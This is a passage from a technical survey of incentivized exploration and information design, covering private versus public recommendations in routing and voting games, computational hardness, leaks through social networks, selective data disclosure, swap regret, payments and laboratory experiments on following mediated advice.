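A public message also fails to stop drivers from crowding onto the better road. Suppose the side road always takes 60 minutes. On a clear day, the time on the main road is proportional to the number of drivers using it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone does and 30 if half do. On half of all days, an accident adds 120 minutes to the main road. Whatever the planner announces, drivers move to the main road until they expect it to be no faster than the side road, so the average trip takes 60 minutes.

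Private recommendations reduce this to 52.5 minutes. On clear days the planner tells a random half of the drivers to take the main road and the rest to take the side road. On accident days it tells everyone to take the side road. A driver told to take the side road thinks the chance of a clear day is 1/3, so expects the main road to take 1/3 · 30 + 2/3 · 120 = 90 minutes. The driver therefore obeys, and traffic flows as it would if the planner could assign every route.

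*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) shows when a planner can achieve this on a broader class of networks. It covers only "fair" policies, which give everyone making the same trip the same odds of receiving each message. The policy in the example is fair in this sense, although on a clear day some drivers' trips are twice as fast as others'.

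If delays rise linearly with traffic, private recommendations can save only a limited amount of time. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that drivers who know the state of the roads take at most 4/3 as long, on average, as they would if someone assigned their routes. Publishing the state therefore makes average travel time at most a third longer than the lowest that any advice could achieve. Clear days in the example reach the 4/3 limit, at 60 minutes against 45. This limit applies only to today's travel times, and publication can still end exploration altogether, as it does in the example with two routes.

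### When some agents see other agents' messages

Many organizations fall between the two extremes. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies firms in which supervisors see whatever a supplier tells their subordinates. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the supplier needs at least two of three managers to buy it. Manager 1 buys if the chance that it is good is at least 1/2, and managers 2 and 3 need a chance of at least 2/3.

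- **Private messages always succeed.** The supplier tells manager 1 nothing, so manager 1 buys. It recommends the product to both of the others if it is good, and to one of them at random if it is bad. A manager who receives the recommendation thinks the product is good with probability 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3, and buys.
- **A message to all three succeeds with probability 3/4.** Any two buyers include manager 2 or manager 3, so the shared belief must reach 2/3. Since beliefs average to the prior of 1/2, this can happen in at most ½ ÷ ⅔ = 3/4 of cases.
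- **If manager 1 reads the others' messages, the best scheme succeeds with probability 5/6.** The fully private scheme would now succeed only half the time, because manager 1 could tell when the product was bad. Instead, whether the product is good or bad, the supplier recommends it to just one of the other two in two-thirds of cases. Manager 1 learns nothing from this and still buys. In the remaining third, the supplier tells the truth.

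So even when a firm has a supervisor who sees everything, the supplier does better if the two subordinates cannot see each other's messages.

### Why good public messages are hard to find

If agents do not affect one another and the planner wants as many as possible to act, private persuasion splits into a separate small problem for each agent. With a public message, the planner must solve these problems together, because what encourages one agent may discourage another. Dughmi and Xu prove that finding a public policy within any constant factor of the best one is NP-hard in this setting.

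The proof uses *n* agents and *n* equally likely states, one for each agent. An agent who acts gains 1/2 in their own state, loses 1 in the state of any rival, and loses 1/(4*n*) in every other state. Rivalry is mutual. Suppose Ann and Bob are rivals and both act after the same message. Ann must think her own state at least twice as likely as Bob's, and Bob must think his at least twice as likely as Ann's. Because they share the same belief, both states must have probability zero, and then neither can gain by acting. So no two agents who act after the same message can be rivals. A good public policy would reveal large groups without rivals, and finding such groups is a classic hard problem in graph theory.

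The problem is much easier if there are few states. With two states, a public belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and each agent who chooses between two actions switches at one threshold. The thresholds of *n* agents divide this range into at most *n* + 1 intervals, and no agent's choice changes within an interval, so the planner has few cases to compare. Xu extends this idea to any fixed number of states and gets a polynomial-time algorithm for any objective. With few states, private persuasion can be harder than public persuasion. Xu notes that Babichenko and Barman proved that even getting arbitrarily close to the best private policy is NP-hard with two states and a *submodular* objective (one with diminishing returns).

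In an exploration problem, however, each possible record is a separate state, and the number of records grows quickly. Ten roads that may each be good or bad give 1,024 possible records.

The planner can also settle for an approximate answer. If agents tolerate a small expected loss from obeying, and the objective is submodular and does not depend on the state, Xu's method gets as close as the planner likes to the best public policy in polynomial time. This suits a planner who mainly wants at least one trial, but doesn't help one who needs a fixed number of agents to act together. Castiglioni and colleagues show that in a voting problem of the latter kind, even a rough approximation takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the size of the problem. For *n* = 1,000, that is around 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants. Their proof assumes the *exponential time hypothesis*, which holds that 3SAT,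 a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

They also give an algorithm that runs in roughly this time by considering only beliefs that put equal weight on a small sample of states. This leaves far fewer beliefs to check, and a sample whose size grows with log *n* is enough to keep every agent's expected payoffs nearly unchanged.

When agents affect one another, the problem is hard even with only two of them. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2015) studies a planner who publicly informs two players with exactly opposed interests and wants to help one of them. Under the same hypothesis, finding a policy within a small fixed distance of the best one again takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps. For road networks with linear delays, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that improving on the factor of 4/3 is NP-hard. A planner restricted to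 public messages therefore has no efficient general method that is guaranteed to do better than publishing everything.

When recommendations are only partially visible, the best policy can be hard to compute. Zabarnyi finds it in polynomial time if there are two states, each agent has at most one direct supervisor and the planner cares only about how many agents act. The problem becomes NP-hard even for chains of three people if the objective is supermodular, though such objectives are easy to handle in private persuasion.

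### Why a planner might still speak publicly

Xu gives three reasons to study public messages even though they give the planner a lower payoff. Reaching every agent separately may be impractical, agents may tell one another what they heard, and giving people different information may seem unfair.

The private scheme with two routes is highly vulnerable to drivers talking. If one driver is told to take route 2 and the other route 1, they can compare recommendations and learn that route 1's payoff is 1. The driver chosen to explore then refuses. A shared message gives them nothing to compare and still produces a trial two-thirds of the time. If the chance that the drivers compare recommendations doesn't depend on route 1's payoff, the shared message is better once that chance exceeds 1/3.

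The fairness argument is weaker in this example. A shared message treats the drivers alike, whereas the private scheme sends one of them down a route that is probably worse. But before the recommendations go out, each driver expects 0.55 under the private scheme and only 0.5 under the shared message at its limit of 2/3. The private scheme also guarantees the planner a trial.

Public messages are also easier to audit. Anyone who records the announcements can check how often the planner made each one. With private recommendations, even every seller's complete records may not be enough unless the auditor can match them by day. In the market, the organizer promises to send both sellers to B one day in seven, and each seller hears "go to B" on four days in seven. An organizer who instead sent both to B on four days in seven, and both to A on the other three, would give each seller the same mix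 of recommendations.

All the comparisons so far assume that the planner keeps to its announced policy. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies a committee chair who cannot make such a promise. The chair runs a test whose design everyone knows, sees the result privately, and decides whether to propose a project. The project goes ahead if enough members vote for it. In private, a chair who wants the project will always tell each member whatever is most likely to win that member's vote. The members know this, so they learn nothing from the private messages beyond what they learn from the proposal itself. The chair can therefore achieve any outcome with public messages that it can achieve with private ones.

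In a version of the model where payoffs are linear in the state, public messages are strictly better than private ones exactly when two members each share some interests with the chair but conflict with each other. A chair speaking privately could tell both members that the project favours them, but in public the chair has to side with one, which gives that member a reason to believe the message. Du and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on voting by Chan and others, in which the sender can commit and private messages are better.

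## Leaks and partial disclosure: choosing what to reveal

Most services can neither keep their records secret nor publish them in full. Hotel guests talk over breakfast, drivers see which way the car ahead turns, and review sites show some reviews before others. Some of this information leaks against the planner's wishes, and the planner releases some on purpose.

### Agents who see what their friends did

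A scheme can fail if an agent sees a single earlier action. In the earlier example with R₁ uniform between −1 and 5, the second agent tries action 2 if R₁ is at most 1, and the third is the first to try it if R₁ is between 1 and 2.46. Suppose the third agent sees the second take action 1 and then gets a recommendation to take action 2. The third agent can infer that R₁ is between 1 and 2.46, so action 1 pays 1.73 on average. Action 2 averages 0, so the agent refuses.

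*Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) replaces the thresholds with a scheme in which no explorer relies on earlier discoveries. The planner recommends action 2 to an explorer if R₁ is below m₂, the prior mean of action 2, or falls in that explorer's own slice of the values above m₂. Each slice is sized so that R₁ averages m₂ across all the cases in which that explorer is recommended action 2. In the example, the slices end at 1, √2, √3 and so on up to √25 = 5, so there are 25 explorers. The threshold scheme needed only five because it also used what earlier explorers had found.

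The new scheme can still work in a network where agents see earlier friends' actions but not their payoffs. An explorer must not see another explorer take action 1, since that would rule out bad news, and a common friend could pass on the same information. The planner therefore chooses explorers who are neither friends nor friends of friends, and recommends action 1 to everyone it skips. Each skipped agent sees at most one explorer. Even if that explorer took action 2, the expected value of R₁ is still m₂, so the skipped agent has no reason to switch.

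In a line of a million agents with at most 30 friends each, one explorer rules out at most 30 + 30² = 930 others as explorers. The planner can then find its 25 explorers within about 22,000 agents, or 2 per cent of the line. With 1,000 friends each, the first explorer might rule out everybody. In general, if nobody in a line of T agents has more than T^α friends, exploration takes on the order of T^(2α) agents. When α is below 1/2, this share of the line shrinks towards zero as T grows.

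A few agents may have far more friends than this. An explorer who sees one of these hubs take action 1 can infer that R₁ is not in the bad-news range. The planner therefore divides that range into equally bad parts and starts a new part each time a hub arrives, so the hub reveals information only about the parts already used. Each part contains less bad news, so the planner needs more explorers. Nine hubs would raise the number of explorers in the example from 25 to 250. With up to T^β hubs, the average payoff still approaches the best possible if 2α + β < 1.

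Bahar and colleagues call this bound tight, but their proof covers only the extreme case in which everyone sees everyone, not every network beyond the bound. When everyone sees everyone, whoever tries action 2 first knows that nobody has tried it before, so R₁ must average at most m₂ over the cases in which anyone tries it. In the example, the chance that anyone ever tries action 2 is therefore at most 1/3, and exploration by the second agent alone can reach that limit.

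### Guests who hear about the last meal

Agents who see earlier agents' payoffs are harder to persuade. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) describes an innkeeper who has one room and is allergic to shellfish. Guests choose between a familiar seafood restaurant and a new one. At check-in, each guest meets the previous guest and hears where they ate and whether they enjoyed it.

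Suppose the new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and guests enjoy 70 per cent of meals there if it is good and 30 per cent if it is bad. The familiar restaurant is worth 0.45. The first guest tries the new one, which is worth 0.5 on average. If the meal disappoints, the second guest's estimate of the new restaurant drops to 0.42, so that guest chooses the familiar one. The third guest and everyone after that copy the second. Even a good new restaurant therefore loses all its later guests at least 30 per cent of the time. Advising only every other guest would not solve the problem, because guests would still learn about earlier meals through the guests in between.

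The innkeeper's solution has three phases.

1. The innkeeper lets K guests choose for themselves, where K meals at the new restaurant would be enough to judge it.
2. If all K guests ate there and most were satisfied, the innkeeper tosses a biased coin to decide whether to recommend the new restaurant to everyone from then on. If the coin goes the other way, or if the first phase ended differently, the innkeeper announces a switching phase. Guests now go to the new restaurant unless the previous guest has just had a bad meal there, in which case they go to the familiar one.
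3. After K switches in each direction, the innkeeper recommends whichever restaurant looks better to everyone who follows.

The coin's bias makes the two restaurants equally attractive to a guest who knows only that the switching phase is under way. They stay equally attractive to a guest who hears about a bad meal, because the phase ends after K switches each way. Exactly K guests therefore hear about a bad meal, whatever the restaurant's quality. Guests arrive in random order, so each is equally likely to be one of the K whether the restaurant is good or bad, and learns nothing about quality from the news. If the phase had a fixed length, more guests would hear about bad meals when the restaurant was bad, so hearing about one would count against it.

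The line may end before the last switch, which would disturb the balance slightly. Bahar and colleagues correct this by paying guests who switch. The total payment can be as small as the planner likes, but a smaller budget requires a longer line. The average payoff then comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, though the theorem does not give a rate for the growth of regret.

The method also requires the new restaurant to look better at the start. Otherwise nobody would try it. Everyone already knows how good the familiar restaurant is, so the innkeeper could never have bad news about it.

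### When the planner does not know who is informed

Chakarov and colleagues study a planner that, unlike the one in the network and at the inn, does not know what each agent has seen. They take the earlier example, in which R₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, R₂ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and the planner learns both payoffs after three agents. They then give each agent a 50% chance of privately seeing the whole history.

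For a recommendation to be incentive-compatible, both informed and uninformed agents must now be willing to follow it. When R₁ is above 0.4, an informed agent will not try action 2, which is worth 0.4 on average. The planner cannot tell who is informed, so it can never recommend action 2 in those cases. The probability that R₁ is above 0.4 and action 2 is still better is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and agents then lose 0.3 on average. The expected loss is 0.072 per round, or 72,000 over a million agents.

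The loss would disappear if the planner knew which agents were informed. It could recommend the myopic choice to them and run the usual three-agent policy on only the uninformed agents, who would arrive every two rounds on average.

A planner without this knowledge can still explore if it stops requiring everyone to obey. Chakarov and colleagues assume only that agents avoid *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if another is at least as good in every situation consistent with what the agent knows, and better in at least one. The planner follows the three-agent policy, still sending only the names of actions, but repeats any recommendation that an agent ignores. Informed agents may refuse to explore, but eventually an uninformed agent accepts.

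The paper argues that uninformed agents accept because the recommendation would be the better choice at each stage of the original policy. This overlooks when the planner has to repeat the recommendation. Informed agents refuse to try action 2 only when R₁ is above 0.4, so the planner repeats the recommendation exactly when action 2 has the lower expected reward. With half the agents informed, the policy still works, and an uninformed third agent who hears "take action 2" expects to gain about 0.03 by obeying. If more than about 64 per cent were informed, that agent would refuse, and the planner would have to spread the exploration over more agents. If all were informed, no message would help, as under full publicity.

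Avoiding dominated actions also leaves agents free to break ties as they like. Suppose action 1 always pays 1/2 and action 2 pays a uniform random amount between 0 and 1. Both average 1/2, so the first agent may take either. Chakarov and colleagues have the planner send the second agent a number. If the first agent took action 2, the number is its payoff. Otherwise it is a random number between 1/2 and 1. A second agent who receives a number above 1/2 knows that action 2 is either proven to be better or untried and equally good on average, so action 1 is dominated and the agent takes action 2. After two agents, the planner knows both payoffs. Recommending action 2 in the same cases would also work, so sending a number is not essential.

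These repairs depend on agents always choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose instead that they accept any action whose expected payoff is within 0.04 of the best. Action 1 pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, action 2 pays 0.48 or 0.51 with equal probability, and nobody has outside information. Agents who maximize exactly start with action 1, and if it pays 0, the planner can get them to try action 2 by announcing that payoff. Agents who maximize approximately may start with action 2, which averages 0.495, and stay with it. The planner then never learns action 1's payoff, so it cannot show them that action 1 is better by more than 0.04. The expected loss is about 0.25 per round.

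The same tolerance helps the planner if agents use it to follow slightly unfavourable advice, but it does harm here because they use it to stay with an action they chose themselves.

### What silence gives away

Agents also learn from what the planner does not say. *Crowd Learning without Herding* (Glazer, Kremer and Perry, 2015) studies agents who have to pay for their own research, such as investors on a crowdfunding platform. The planner sees who invests, but not what research they did or how the investment turned out.

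Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the right decision is worth 1. Research costs 0.05 and detects an existing flaw half the time, but never reports a flaw in a sound project. Research is worthwhile for an investor who believes the chance that the project is sound is between about 0.37 and 0.9. The first investor therefore does the research and declines only if it reveals a flaw.

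If the planner stays silent until someone declines and then warns everyone, an investor who hears nothing concludes that no earlier investor found a flaw. The chance that the project is sound rises to 0.67 for the second investor, 0.8 for the third, 0.89 for the fourth and 0.94 for the fifth, who invests without doing research. The fifth investor learns as much from the silence as from a full record. If the planner could give orders and valued each investor's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous one's, it would have the first seven do research.

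To keep the fifth investor willing to do research, the planner must sometimes request it despite already knowing of a flaw. Here it must do so in about 5 per cent of such cases to bring the investor's belief back down to 0.9. That research is wasted, and half of the investors asked to do it miss the flaw and put money into a bad project.

Glazer and colleagues find that the planner should publish everything while agents would do research anyway, then hide some of what it knows, and return to full disclosure when hiding information does more harm than good. The planner gathers less information under this policy than it would if it could give agents orders. Unlike most of the schemes discussed so far, the policy works equally well with public announcements.

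### Showing each agent part of the record

If what a planner withholds depends on what it has learned, agents can infer something from its silence. The planner can avoid this by deciding what to withhold before there are any results. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach in place of recommendations. Before anyone arrives, the planner fixes which earlier agents' choices and ratings each later agent will see, so it cannot pick out favourable reviews. Anyone who sees an agent's rating also sees everything that agent saw, so they don't have to guess at hidden reasons for the choice and can take their part of the record at face value.

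The simplest design has two levels. The planner divides the first agents into *focus groups*. Agents in a group choose one after another, and each sees only the results of the group's earlier members. Everyone who arrives after the focus groups sees the whole record.

Exploration here happens by chance. In the earlier example with two noisy roads, drivers tried the side road once slow trips on the main road outnumbered quick ones. If the main road is quick on 60 per cent of trips, this eventually happens in two-thirds of long lines of drivers, so a single line has a 1/3 chance of never trying the side road. With ten separate lines, the chance that none tries it is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. Bad luck can mislead a single public line, but a planner with many independent lines can benefit from it by pooling their results.

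With about T^(2/3) focus groups, regret is also of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, the usual rate when the exploration schedule is fixed in advance.

### Adding levels that respond to results

A planner who fixes everything in advance can still adapt to results. Immorlica and colleagues achieve this with a middle level, which they analyze for two actions. They sort the focus groups into batches and give each batch its own second-level agents, who see only that batch's results. If one action is much better, it looks better in every batch, and all the second-level agents take it. If the actions are close, chance makes action 1 look better in some batches and action 2 in others. The second-level agents then split between the two, which gives the planner many more trials of both. Further exploration happens only when it is needed, without anyone deciding on it after seeing the results.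 This design reduces regret to order T^(4/7).

With L levels, the exponent is 2^(L−1)/(2^L − 1), which is 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15 for two, three and four levels. It approaches 1/2, the best possible, as L grows, and about log log T levels are enough to match √T up to logarithmic factors. A version with more levels also has regret of order 1/Δ whenever 1/Δ is smaller than √T, where Δ is again the gap between the two best actions. In this version, every agent sees a substantial share of the earlier record.

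If every group needed its own set of earlier groups, the number of focus groups would multiply with each added level. To avoid this, the planner lets groups share old records but gives them different samples from the level just below. The sharing does little harm because the level just below is much larger than all the earlier ones, so its results make up most of what each group sees.

These rates are for extremely long lines of agents. With the constants in the three-level proof, the middle level fits only if the line has more than 10²⁴ agents. Two levels are more realistic. With two levels, if focus groups gather data on the neglected action eight times more slowly than a planner giving orders would, regret only doubles. In simulations of focus groups, Immorlica and colleagues found that this slowdown is acceptable when agents' initial opinions are weak but grows quickly as those opinions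 get stronger.

### What the focus groups need

The groups have to be independent. If everyone can see the results of a small set of early agents, such as celebrities whose experiences become known outside the platform, there is a fixed chance that those agents settle on the worse action and everyone else follows. The agents in a group also have to act in sequence. If reviews appear late, many early members may pick the same action without seeing one another's results. That action's average result can then become so well established that no later bad luck will lead anyone to try the alternative.

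Smaller leaks are tolerable. Members of a focus group can hear from family and friends outside it, as long as there are no more of these outsiders than group members and no two groups share any of them. In the three-level design, second-level agents may also see a limited number of agents from other batches.

These restrictions let the planner drop several assumptions about agents. Agents need not share a prior, work out why the planner sent a message, or accept advice without evidence. Some may be optimistic and others pessimistic, and the planner doesn't have to know which. Each agent estimates every action's average payoff from the ratings it sees and takes the action with the highest estimate.

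However, after a fixed number of ratings, the theorems require each estimate to lie within 1/(16√n) of the observed average, where *n* is the number of ratings. With 100 ratings, that is 0.006, about an eighth of the ordinary sampling error. Bayesian agents with Beta priors meet this condition once they have enough data, because the effect of their prior shrinks faster than the permitted margin, but agents with a lasting preference for one action do not. Agents must also believe that the planner did not select the reviews by their content, and the model assumes that everyone has the same tastes and reports honestly.

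### Comparing the designs

The guarantees below apply to different problems. The network scheme and the repeated recommendations assume fixed payoffs, and the innkeeper knows that the new restaurant has one of two possible quality levels. The focus groups are for noisy payoffs with averages anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. All rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Design | What an agent sees | Assumed behaviour | Guarantee |
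|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers spread over a network (Bahar and colleagues) | A message and friends' earlier actions | Follows Bayes's rule and obeys when indifferent | Regret of order T^(2α+β) |
| Switching phase at the inn (Bahar and colleagues) | A message and the previous agent's action and payoff | The same, with tiny payments | Average payoff within any chosen margin of the best |
| Repeated recommendations (Chakarov and colleagues) | A recommendation and, for half the agents, the full history | Avoids dominated actions | Bounded regret in the example |
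| Requests for research (Glazer and colleagues) | A recommendation and any research they pay for | Follows Bayes's rule | Highest discounted payoff that agents' incentives allow |
| Focus groups, two levels (Immorlica and colleagues) | Own group's record, or the full record after the groups finish | Keeps estimates close to observed averages | Regret of order T^(2/3) |
| Three levels, two actions (Immorlica and colleagues) | An unselected part of the record, later all of it | The same | Regret of order T^(4/7) |
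| Many levels (Immorlica and colleagues) | An unselected part of the record | The same | Regret of order √T, or 1/Δ if that is smaller |

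## Checking whether agents will follow: beliefs, commitment and observed behaviour

Focus groups require few assumptions about agents, but most recommendation schemes assume that agents share the planner's prior, want the same things and trust the planner to keep to its policy. Most also have to work for agents who know their exact place in line. When one of these assumptions is wrong, some agents may refuse to follow recommendations, and which agents refuse often suggests which assumption is wrong.

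### Agents who are unsure of their place

Agents who think they are equally likely to be at any place in line will accept the policy that a planner would choose if it could give orders. With two actions, an agent who obeys expects the policy's average payoff, which is at least m₁ because the planner could have sent everyone to action 1. An agent who disobeys only when told to take action 2 always takes action 1 and expects exactly m₁, so obeying is at least as good.

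Uncertainty about arrival order can make exploration possible where it was hopeless before. In an earlier example, no driver who knew their place would leave a main road worth at least 0.6, and 0.8 on average, for a side road worth 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Now suppose there are two drivers and neither knows who is first. The planner sends the first down the side road, and sends the second there only if it turned out to be worth 10. By obeying a recommendation to take the side road rather than switching, a driver gains

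½ · (0.5 − 0.8) + ½ · 0.05 · (10 − 0.8) = 0.08

on average, counting cases without that recommendation as zero. Both drivers obey.

Most agents know something about their place in line. Kremer and colleagues give the example of drivers who know whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. In their model, the first agent knows they are first, and each later agent knows only which block of the line they are in. A threshold policy is still optimal, but only the first agent in each block explores. If a later member of the block would have explored at some value of R₁, the planner can have the first member explore instead. The block's total exploration loss stays the same, and the members in between benefit from the discovery.

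In the example with R₁ uniform between −1 and 5 and R₂ uniform between −5 and 5, agent 2 explores only when R₁ is at most 1 if all agents know their place in the sequence. If agents 2 and 3 form a block, meaning that they cannot tell which of them comes first, agent 2 can explore when R₁ is as high as 2.80. The limit is 3.91 with a block of three, and with a block of five agent 2 can explore whatever R₁ is. Kremer and colleagues prove that merging neighbouring blocks never hurts the planner.

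The weakness of such a policy is that agents gain by learning their place in the order. If agent 2 in the block of five knew its place, it would know that "take action 2" carries no information about R₁, which averages 2, and would refuse. Refusals concentrated among the earliest arrivals therefore suggest that agents know their places better than the planner assumed. The planner can then return to the threshold schedule for known places. Kremer and colleagues suggest that the planner might use that schedule anyway, so that agents don't waste effort on learning their places.

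### Low swap regret as a reason to obey

Blocks still require a shared prior. Ramalingam and colleagues remove this requirement by using *swap regret*, which a planner can keep low without knowing anyone's beliefs. Swap regret is how much more agents would have earned, on average per round, if every recommendation of each action *a* had been replaced with the action *b* that would have earned the most across those rounds. Ordinary regret is less demanding because it replaces every recommendation with the same action.

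For example, suppose the planner advises 1,000 drivers and sends 200 of them down the side road, where they average 0.45. They would have averaged 0.55 on the main road, so moving all 200 there would add 20 in total. If the other 800 have nothing to gain by switching, swap regret is 20/1,000 = 0.02 per round. A driver who expects these figures, and thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, would gain 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 on average by taking the main road when advised to take the side road.

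Swap regret is thus the obedience constraint averaged over places in line. If it were zero, agents who didn't know their place would follow recommendations regardless of their beliefs about payoffs. Real algorithms only bring it close to zero, but some do so for every possible sequence of payoffs, so agents with conflicting priors can all expect it to be low.

The division by 0.2 is the difficulty, because low swap regret promises little about a recommendation that the planner hardly ever makes. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that each agent gives every action a probability of at least α of being the best by a margin of Δ or more. If *a* really is better by Δ, an algorithm with low regret must recommend it most of the time, or its losses would add up. An agent who expects regret of *r* per round therefore expects to hear "take *a*" with probability at least α(1 − r/Δ), and can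 gain at most

r / [α(1 − r/Δ)]

by disobeying. Here *r* includes an allowance for chance variation in payoffs. When payoffs don't change over time, ordinary regret is enough for this bound.

Suppose an agent believes their place is equally likely to be anywhere in a window of L places, out of T in the line. This agent cares about the average regret within that window. The scheme uses an existing algorithm whose total regret in any window is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. The average therefore shrinks to zero only if L grows faster than about √T.

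The constants matter in practice. With a million agents, two actions, α = 0.2, Δ = 0.1 and the unspecified constant in the regret bound set to 1, an agent with no idea of their place in the sequence can gain at most about 0.05 by disobeying. If the agent can narrow their place down to 100,000 positions, the bound rises to 0.9, which is almost worthless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Tuning the algorithm to windows of that length lowers the bound to 0.18 but weakens the guarantees over longer periods. The 113,495th customer's uncertainty of 500 places either way is only a rough indication of scale, because with 113,495 customers, two actions and the same constant, the untuned bound on average regret over such a window is 1.7, more than the whole range of payoffs.

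The guarantee still requires agents to regard every action as possibly the best, expect others to follow recommendations, and accept a small expected loss. Their beliefs about their place in line must be independent of their beliefs about payoffs. They may believe that payoffs drift, but only by less than about 1/√T per round with T agents, or 0.001 with a million agents. The guarantee holds even for agents who have no idea of their place, because a belief spread over the whole line is a mixture of beliefs about shorter windows, and the guarantee carries over to any such mixture.

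### When agents want different things

If agents have different tastes, some may refuse advice that others are right to follow. In the earlier restaurant example from Immorlica and colleagues (2019), the state determines which type of diner would prefer the new restaurant and which would dislike it. For the type that would prefer it, the new restaurant is worth 4 and the familiar one 3. For the other type, the new restaurant is worth 0 and the familiar one 2.

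Suppose the planner has learned the state but cannot see diners' types. It says "new place" if the state favours meat-eaters and "familiar place" if it favours vegans. Meat-eaters always follow this advice, while vegans always do the opposite, because they infer from "new place" that they would dislike it and from "familiar place" that they would do better at the new one. Half of all diners disobey, yet everyone uses the advice to find their best meal. Their average payoff is 3, compared with 2.5 if they all stayed with the familiar place.

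A low follow rate is therefore poor evidence of distrust until the planner breaks it down by type. If refusals depend on the agents' types rather than when they arrive, the planner can send a menu that names an action for each type. Every diner in this example would follow such a menu. Diners have no reason to lie about their type if the planner asks after the meal, because they have already chosen.

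*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, to agents whose types the planner cannot see. It also covers actions with related payoffs and recommendations that carry extra information.

### The temptation to recommend too much

A planner that cares only about the agents' total payoff still has a reason to break its promise. In the uniform example with 100 agents, suppose the first agent finds that R₁ is 2. Sending agent 2 to action 2 lowers that agent's expected payoff by 2, but raises the expected payoff of each of the 98 later agents by 0.45, or 44 in total. Once the planner has seen R₁, it would want agent 2 to explore whenever R₁ is at most 4.09.

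Agent 2 would accept a policy that recommends action 2 only when R₁ is at most 1. If the planner cannot commit to that policy, agent 2 expects it to recommend action 2 whenever R₁ is below 4.09. R₁ averages 1.54 in those cases, while action 2 averages 0, so agent 2 ignores the recommendation, even when R₁ is negative and following it would be in the agent's own interest. A planner that can prove the value of R₁ can still publish it when it is negative. Agent 2 then tries action 2 with probability 1/6, compared with 1/3 under the committed policy.

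Immorlica and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that some power to commit "appears necessary to make any progress". The argument about unknown places gives one exception. If agents think every place is equally likely, they accept the policy that the planner would choose anyway, so with two actions the planner has no promise to break.

The designs based on selective disclosure require less trust. Agents only have to believe that the planner follows its list of whose results each agent will see. They don't have to believe that it limits how often it recommends the worse-looking action.

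### What money can buy

Payments can partly make up for insufficient persuasion. Slivkins lists work on monetary incentives by Frazier, Kempe and two co-authors (2014) as related to his own model but technically different. Immorlica and colleagues describe a later study in which agents have private tastes and the planner can pay them. The planner achieves very low regret if each action is the favourite of some type of agent, and variety among agents helps.

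Kremer and colleagues advise the planner to spend its whole budget on agent 2, and the uniform example shows how much it gains by doing so. With an average budget of 0.25, the planner can promise agent 2 a payment of 0.5 for following a recommendation to take action 2, and make that recommendation whenever R₁ is at most 2. R₁ averages 0.5 in those cases, so the payment makes up for the reward agent 2 expects to give up. The planner pays half the time, so it spends 0.25 on average.

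For each agent, the table shows the highest value of R₁ at which the planner has a trial of action 2 by the time that agent has acted.

| Payment | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.46 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| 0.25 to agent 3 | 1 | 3.01 | 4.00 | 4.81 |
| 0.25 to agent 2 | 2 | 3.21 | 4.16 | 4.95 |

Paying agent 2 leaves the planner further ahead at every stage, and agent 3 accepts more exploration without being paid.

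Keeping R₁ private also reduces the payments needed for exploration. If the planner published R₁, it would have to compensate agent 2 in full for each value above zero, and exploring up to R₁ = 2 would cost 0.33 on average instead of 0.25. Payments also work where persuasion cannot. In the example where the main road is always worth at least 0.6, a payment of 0.3 is enough to get one driver to take the side road. An agent 2 who does not trust the planner's recommendations at all would explore for a payment of 2, the difference between the prior means.

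### What people do with private advice

Laboratory studies have mostly used a game called Chicken, or hawk-dove. Two players each choose to be aggressive or cautious. Each would like to be aggressive while the other is cautious, but if both are aggressive, both do badly. A mediator draws a pair of actions from an announced distribution and privately tells each player their own action.

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), Cason and Sharma gave subjects recommendations that satisfied the obedience constraint. If both players followed them, each would earn about 31 points on average, compared with about 20 in the equilibrium where both randomize independently. Subjects were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations, but they did follow them when playing against robots that always obeyed, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore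 came from doubts about what the other player would do, not concern about what that player would earn.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, put the follow rate in the main version of that experiment at roughly 80 per cent. They ran their own experiment with 192 subjects, who played 40 rounds against changing opponents and received recommendations in 20 of them. If both players were cautious, each earned 7. If both were aggressive, they earned nothing. If only one was aggressive, that player earned 9 and the cautious one earned 3. Each subject saw one of four kinds of recommendation. The last column shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations if subjects had ignored them and played the independent equilibrium.

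| Recommendations | Obedience constraint | Payoff if all obey | Actual payoff | Followed | Match if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Holds | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73% | 53% |
| Always one aggressive, one cautious | Holds | 6.00 | 5.65 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | Holds | 4.80 | 5.18 | 54% | 48% |
| "Very good" | Fails | 6.80 | 5.35 | 60% | 58% |

The "very good" advice resembles that of a planner who asks for too much. In 80 per cent of rounds, both players were advised to be cautious. If the other player obeyed, a player told to be cautious could expect 6.56 from obeying and 8 from being aggressive. Subjects learned to disregard the advice, and in the last five rounds they followed it only 51 per cent of the time.

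The bad advice satisfied the obedience constraint but would have left both players worse off than the independent equilibrium. Subjects' choices matched it little more often than if they had ignored it, so incentive compatibility was not enough to make people follow. Even the good advice, which was followed 73 per cent of the time, raised the average payoff only from 5.39 without advice to 5.44.

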